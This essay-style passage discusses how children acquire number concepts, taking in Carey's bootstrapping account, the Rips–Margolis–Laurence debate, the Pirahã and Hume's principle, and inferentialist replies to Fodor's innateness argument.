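A child typically spends seven to nine months as a "one"-knower before she learns "two". Some children also spend time as "four"-knowers. Then, usually at about three and a half, children work out that the last word they say when counting a set gives the number of things in it, which psychologists call the cardinal principle. A child who is a "two"-knower on this task is also a "two"-knower on others, such as estimating how many things are in a picture, so the stages don't seem to result from the difficulty of one task.

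Carey explains the sequence as follows:

1. The child memorises "one, two, three, four …" as a list. The words have a fixed order but otherwise mean no more to her than "a, b, c, d". Carey calls such a list a placeholder.
2. She links "one" to a mental model of a single thing. She applies the word to any set that she can match with the model, one thing to one thing.
3. Over many months, she does the same for "two", "three" and sometimes "four", using models with more things in them.
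4. She notices that these are also the first words on her list, and that moving along the list by one word goes with adding one thing to the set.
5. She concludes that this holds for the rest of the list, so each word stands for one more than the word before.

Carey calls this process Quinian bootstrapping, after W. V. O. Quine. Step 1 suits an inferentialist particularly well, because at that point the words have only their relations to one another. But they don't yet have much of an inferential role, because a child who says "five" after "four" is no more drawing a conclusion than someone who says "Tuesday" after "Monday".

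Other psychologists have disagreed about what the child starts with. As Carey (2017) and her colleagues recount, Jean Piaget thought that children had no concepts of whole numbers until they were five or six, because younger children think the number of things changes when someone spreads them out. Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel replied in 1978 that even two-year-olds follow the principles of counting, and suggested that they have an innate mental list that the spoken number words come to label. If so, children learning to count would be putting new words to concepts they already have, as Fodor thought they did in all word learning.

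Children's slow progress from "one" to "four" is hard to explain on this view, because an innate list should let them learn the whole system at once. Le Corre and Carey (2007) concluded that the ability to track a few objects gives the first number words their meanings, and that the rough sense of larger quantities plays no part. Le Corre and Carey (2008) later defended this conclusion in *Why the verbal counting principles are constructed out of representations*, noting that children can't estimate the size of sets larger than four without counting until about six months after they grasp the cardinal principle.

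### A million and ninety-nine

A six-year-old, D.S., told a researcher that numbers stop at "million and ninety-nine" and then start again at zero. When told that there was also a million one hundred, he said he wished there were, but there wasn't. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008), in *Do children learn the integers by induction?*, quote this conversation to show that a child can count competently and still have the wrong idea of what the numbers are like.

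They argue that Carey's induction in step 5 fits the wrong idea as well as the right one. In their example, the twins Fran and Jan have both learned to count to "nine", know what "one", "two" and "three" mean, and conclude that each word stands for one more than the last. Fran then learns the ordinary English numerals, but Jan's parents teach her a list that goes from "nine" to "none" and then back to "one". When Jan sees eleven biscuits, she says there is "one". She is still following the rule, because adding a biscuit always takes her to the next word.

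Margolis and Laurence (2008), in *How to learn the natural numbers*, reply that this works only if Jan never knew exactly what "one" meant. If she first learned that it means one, and not "one or eleven or twenty-one", then she changes its meaning when she applies it to eleven biscuits. Doubting that she could have learned this from small sets raises Kripke's problem again, like doubting that a child has learned "cat" because she might apply it to chickens in Australia.

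Rips and colleagues answer that children often change what they mean by a word. For example, a child may think at first that "shoe" applies only to shoes that nobody is wearing. By one estimate, up to a third of the words children use at that age are too broad or too narrow. They also describe a second list on which "one" to "nine" keep their ordinary meanings for good. On this list, "ten" comes after both "nine" and "nineteen":

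| Number of biscuits | 9 | 10 | 11 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fran says | nine | ten | eleven | nineteen | twenty | twenty-one |
| Jan says (first list) | nine | none | one | nine | none | one |
| Jan says (second list) | nine | ten | eleven | nineteen | ten | eleven |

Jan could learn the second list without revising a word or breaking the rule. She could rule it out only if she knew that the numerals never loop back. But Rips and colleagues argue that if she knew that, the structure of the numerals would explain what she learned, and the induction would add little. Margolis and Laurence think that her concepts could obey such principles without her representing them, just as people can think about water without knowing that it is H₂O. This is true, but the induction doesn't make her concepts obey the principles, so something else must.

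The objection is less serious for an inferentialist than for someone who thinks the induction alone gives number words their meanings. Neither of Jan's lists is the English one. A child who grows up with English hears "nineteen, twenty", and can learn that "thirty" follows "twenty-nine" and "forty" follows "thirty-nine" before she has any idea how many forty is. The list and the induction together then give the right meaning to each word she knows. But she can't learn from the list whether it goes on for ever, and D.S. was wrong about that.

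Margolis and Laurence also object that to notice that each word means exactly one more, a child must be able to represent exactly one, and neither a rough sense of quantity nor the ability to track objects provides a way to do that. Carey relies on the grammar of words like "a" and "some". Margolis and Laurence instead propose an innate number module, a small network with a separate unit for each number up to three or four. Each object the child is tracking sends a signal of 1 to the "one" unit and ½ to the "two" unit, and a unit needs a total of 1 to switch on. A single object therefore switches on only the "one" unit. Two objects switch on the "two" unit, which sends −2 back to the "one" unit, cancelling the 1 + 1 from the objects.

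They say these units mean one and two because of what reliably switches them on, which is a referential account. An inferentialist could accept this account for the first few numbers and explain the meaning of "seventeen" by its place in the list. This would resemble Chalmers's theory, with the first few numbers in the basic tier.

### What good counters don't know

On Carey's account, a child who can count out five objects on request has made the induction and should therefore know that each numeral stands for one more than the last. To check, an experimenter can put four toy frogs in a box, add another while the child watches, and ask whether there are now five or six.

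Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012), in *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?*, tested 84 children who had passed the usual tests for the cardinal principle. Many didn't know that neighbouring numbers on their own count list differ by one, and some couldn't say which of two numbers on the list was larger. Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2016), in *To infinity and beyond*, found that children learn to count years before they apply the "one more" rule to all numbers, which children in the United States usually do at five and a half or six.

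Children don't learn the rule all at once, either. According to *Starting small*, they can work out that five things and one more make six, but not that twenty-five and one more make twenty-six, even though they say "twenty-five, twenty-six" whenever they count that far. Some can add one to very small sets before they are competent counters. Children seem to learn separate facts first and only later see that these follow a rule.

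These findings count against the claim that children understand the whole system as soon as they grasp the cardinal principle. When someone asks a four-year-old for five almonds, she may put down almonds while counting and stop when she says "five". She can follow this procedure correctly without any idea of how five is related to four. Carey could still be right that children eventually make the induction, but they would have to make it later, and they probably need more evidence than the first three or four number words.

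Learning how English builds its numerals may help children learn number concepts. In *Counting to Infinity*, Chu, Cheung and colleagues gave four- and five-year-olds three counting tasks. The children who had worked out a rule for producing new numerals were more likely to believe that numbers never end. But knowing such a rule was not directly linked to knowing that each number is one more than the last, so a child can apparently know that the list of numerals never ends without fully understanding what the numerals mean.

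An inferentialist has to decide what such a child means by "five". She can count out five almonds and check whether there are five chairs, but she doesn't infer "there are five" from "there were four and I added one". On a dispositional version that includes this inference in the role, she hasn't fully acquired the concept. On a normative version, her word already means five, because other people hold her to the inference before she can make it. An atomist can say that she has the concept but doesn't yet know much about it, provided that sets of five reliably activate her symbol. But she can't recognise five things at a glance, so sets of five activate the symbol only because she counts them, and the atomist needs the counting procedure too.

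In *Language, procedures, and the non-perceptual origin of number word meanings*, Barner doubts that children build the numbers out of perception. He thinks the whole numbers arise as a way to explain what we perceive. On this view, "five" is a little like "electron", a word that people understand by learning the system it belongs to. Children can use the number system to explain the small sets they see, but the meanings of number words don't come from what they see.

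### Matching without numbers

The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. They can nevertheless match one set of things to another, one to one. *The Pirahã and the cognitive gap in Frege's theorem* (2026) treats this as a puzzle because of a principle that Gottlob Frege used, now known as Hume's principle:

the number of Fs = the number of Gs if and only if we can pair off the Fs and the Gs with none left over.

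Frege showed that all of ordinary arithmetic follows from this principle and a strong form of logic. The Pirahã seem to have what the right-hand side requires, yet they have no arithmetic. According to the paper, they lack what the left-hand side adds, an operation that takes us from some things to their number, and number words are how people carry out this operation. The paper calls bootstrapping the leading account of how the count list gets its meaning, but says this account leaves open what exactly a child has acquired by the end of the process.

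An inferentialist would naturally put this answer in terms of rules for using "the number of". Hume's principle is an introduction rule for the phrase when read from right to left, and an elimination rule when read from left to right. A person who has no such word can pair cups with saucers without concluding that there are as many cups as saucers. The English-speaking child gains a word with that inferential role, which she can use even when the saucers are in another room.

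The principle also addresses one of Rips and colleagues' worries, that a child might think we could run out of things to add. Frege didn't need an endless supply of objects, because numbers can be counted too. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 are three things, so there is a number 3; the numbers from 0 to 3 are four things, so there is a number 4, and so on. Four-year-olds don't learn it this way, and the paper makes no claim about how children learn. It does lean towards the view that the idea of set size is more basic than that of the next number, partly because children seem to understand them in that order.

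### Does learning a role avoid Fodor's argument?

Georges Rey thinks bootstrapping does not answer Fodor's argument. In *Innate and Learned* (2014), he argues that a child must understand an analogy to use it, so bootstrapping presupposes the expressive power it was meant to explain. The problem is clearest in Carey's last step, where the child concludes that every word on the list stands for one more than the word before. To conclude this, she must be able to think about "one more" and about every word on the list, and if she can do that, she could already have formed the thought "one more than four". Rey also holds that experiments on children show when they start to use a concept rather than when they first have it.

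Carey (2014) answers that people can learn concepts they couldn't have defined using the concepts they already had. Some ways of doing this are easy and others are hard, and she argues that answering Fodor requires studying how each one works. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree that people can learn such concepts but think bootstrapping is only one of several ways to do it. On their account, even someone who grew up alone and without language could acquire the concept of a new animal.

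Numerals may not be the best example for Carey's purpose, because they are among the few words with good definitions. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) built a computer model that learns to count by combining simple operations into rules. The rule it learns is roughly to say "one" if the set has one member, and otherwise to take a member away, count what is left, and say the next word. The model goes through stages like a child's and then suddenly jumps to the full rule, which mere association between words and sets would not explain. *The compositional nature of number concepts* likewise builds numbers from basic operations, of which adding one is the simplest, to predict how often people use each number.

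Fodor could accept all this. The model starts with "take away", "next" and the ability to apply a rule to its own results, and it learns a new combination of them, which his argument always allowed. If children learn to count in the same way, then "seventeen" isn't innate, but the example doesn't show that anyone can learn a concept she couldn't have built from what she already had.

Block's physics student is a better test because she can't define "force" in words she already knows. She can still form a hypothesis about how to use the word, such as "when the question gives the force and the mass, divide the first by the second and write the answer after 'acceleration'". She doesn't need the concept of force to understand this hypothesis, because it is about words and numbers. She may not even need a hypothesis, if working through fifty problems and correcting her mistakes is enough. In both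 cases she acquires the role without first having a thought that contains the concept, so steps 2 and 3 of Fodor's argument no longer show that she must build the concept from old parts.

The student's mistakes and corrections are evidence, and what she ends up with depends on them. This answers an objection Fodor could make, that practice of this kind isn't learning and she might as well have acquired the concept from a blow on the head. A better objection is that she has learned only how to handle the symbols on an exam paper, which doesn't yet amount to thinking about forces. Whether it does depends on whether inferentialists are right about what having a concept involves. If they are, the student can acquire the concept by acquiring its inferential role. Their answer to Fodor therefore works, but they can't use it as independent evidence for their theory.

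People cannot learn the most basic logical words by testing hypotheses, since, as Boghossian argued, nobody can gather evidence for modus ponens before accepting it. So they must be disposed to make some inferences before they can test anything. Fodor would call those dispositions innate, and he may well be right about "if", but that would not show that a concept like carburettor is innate.
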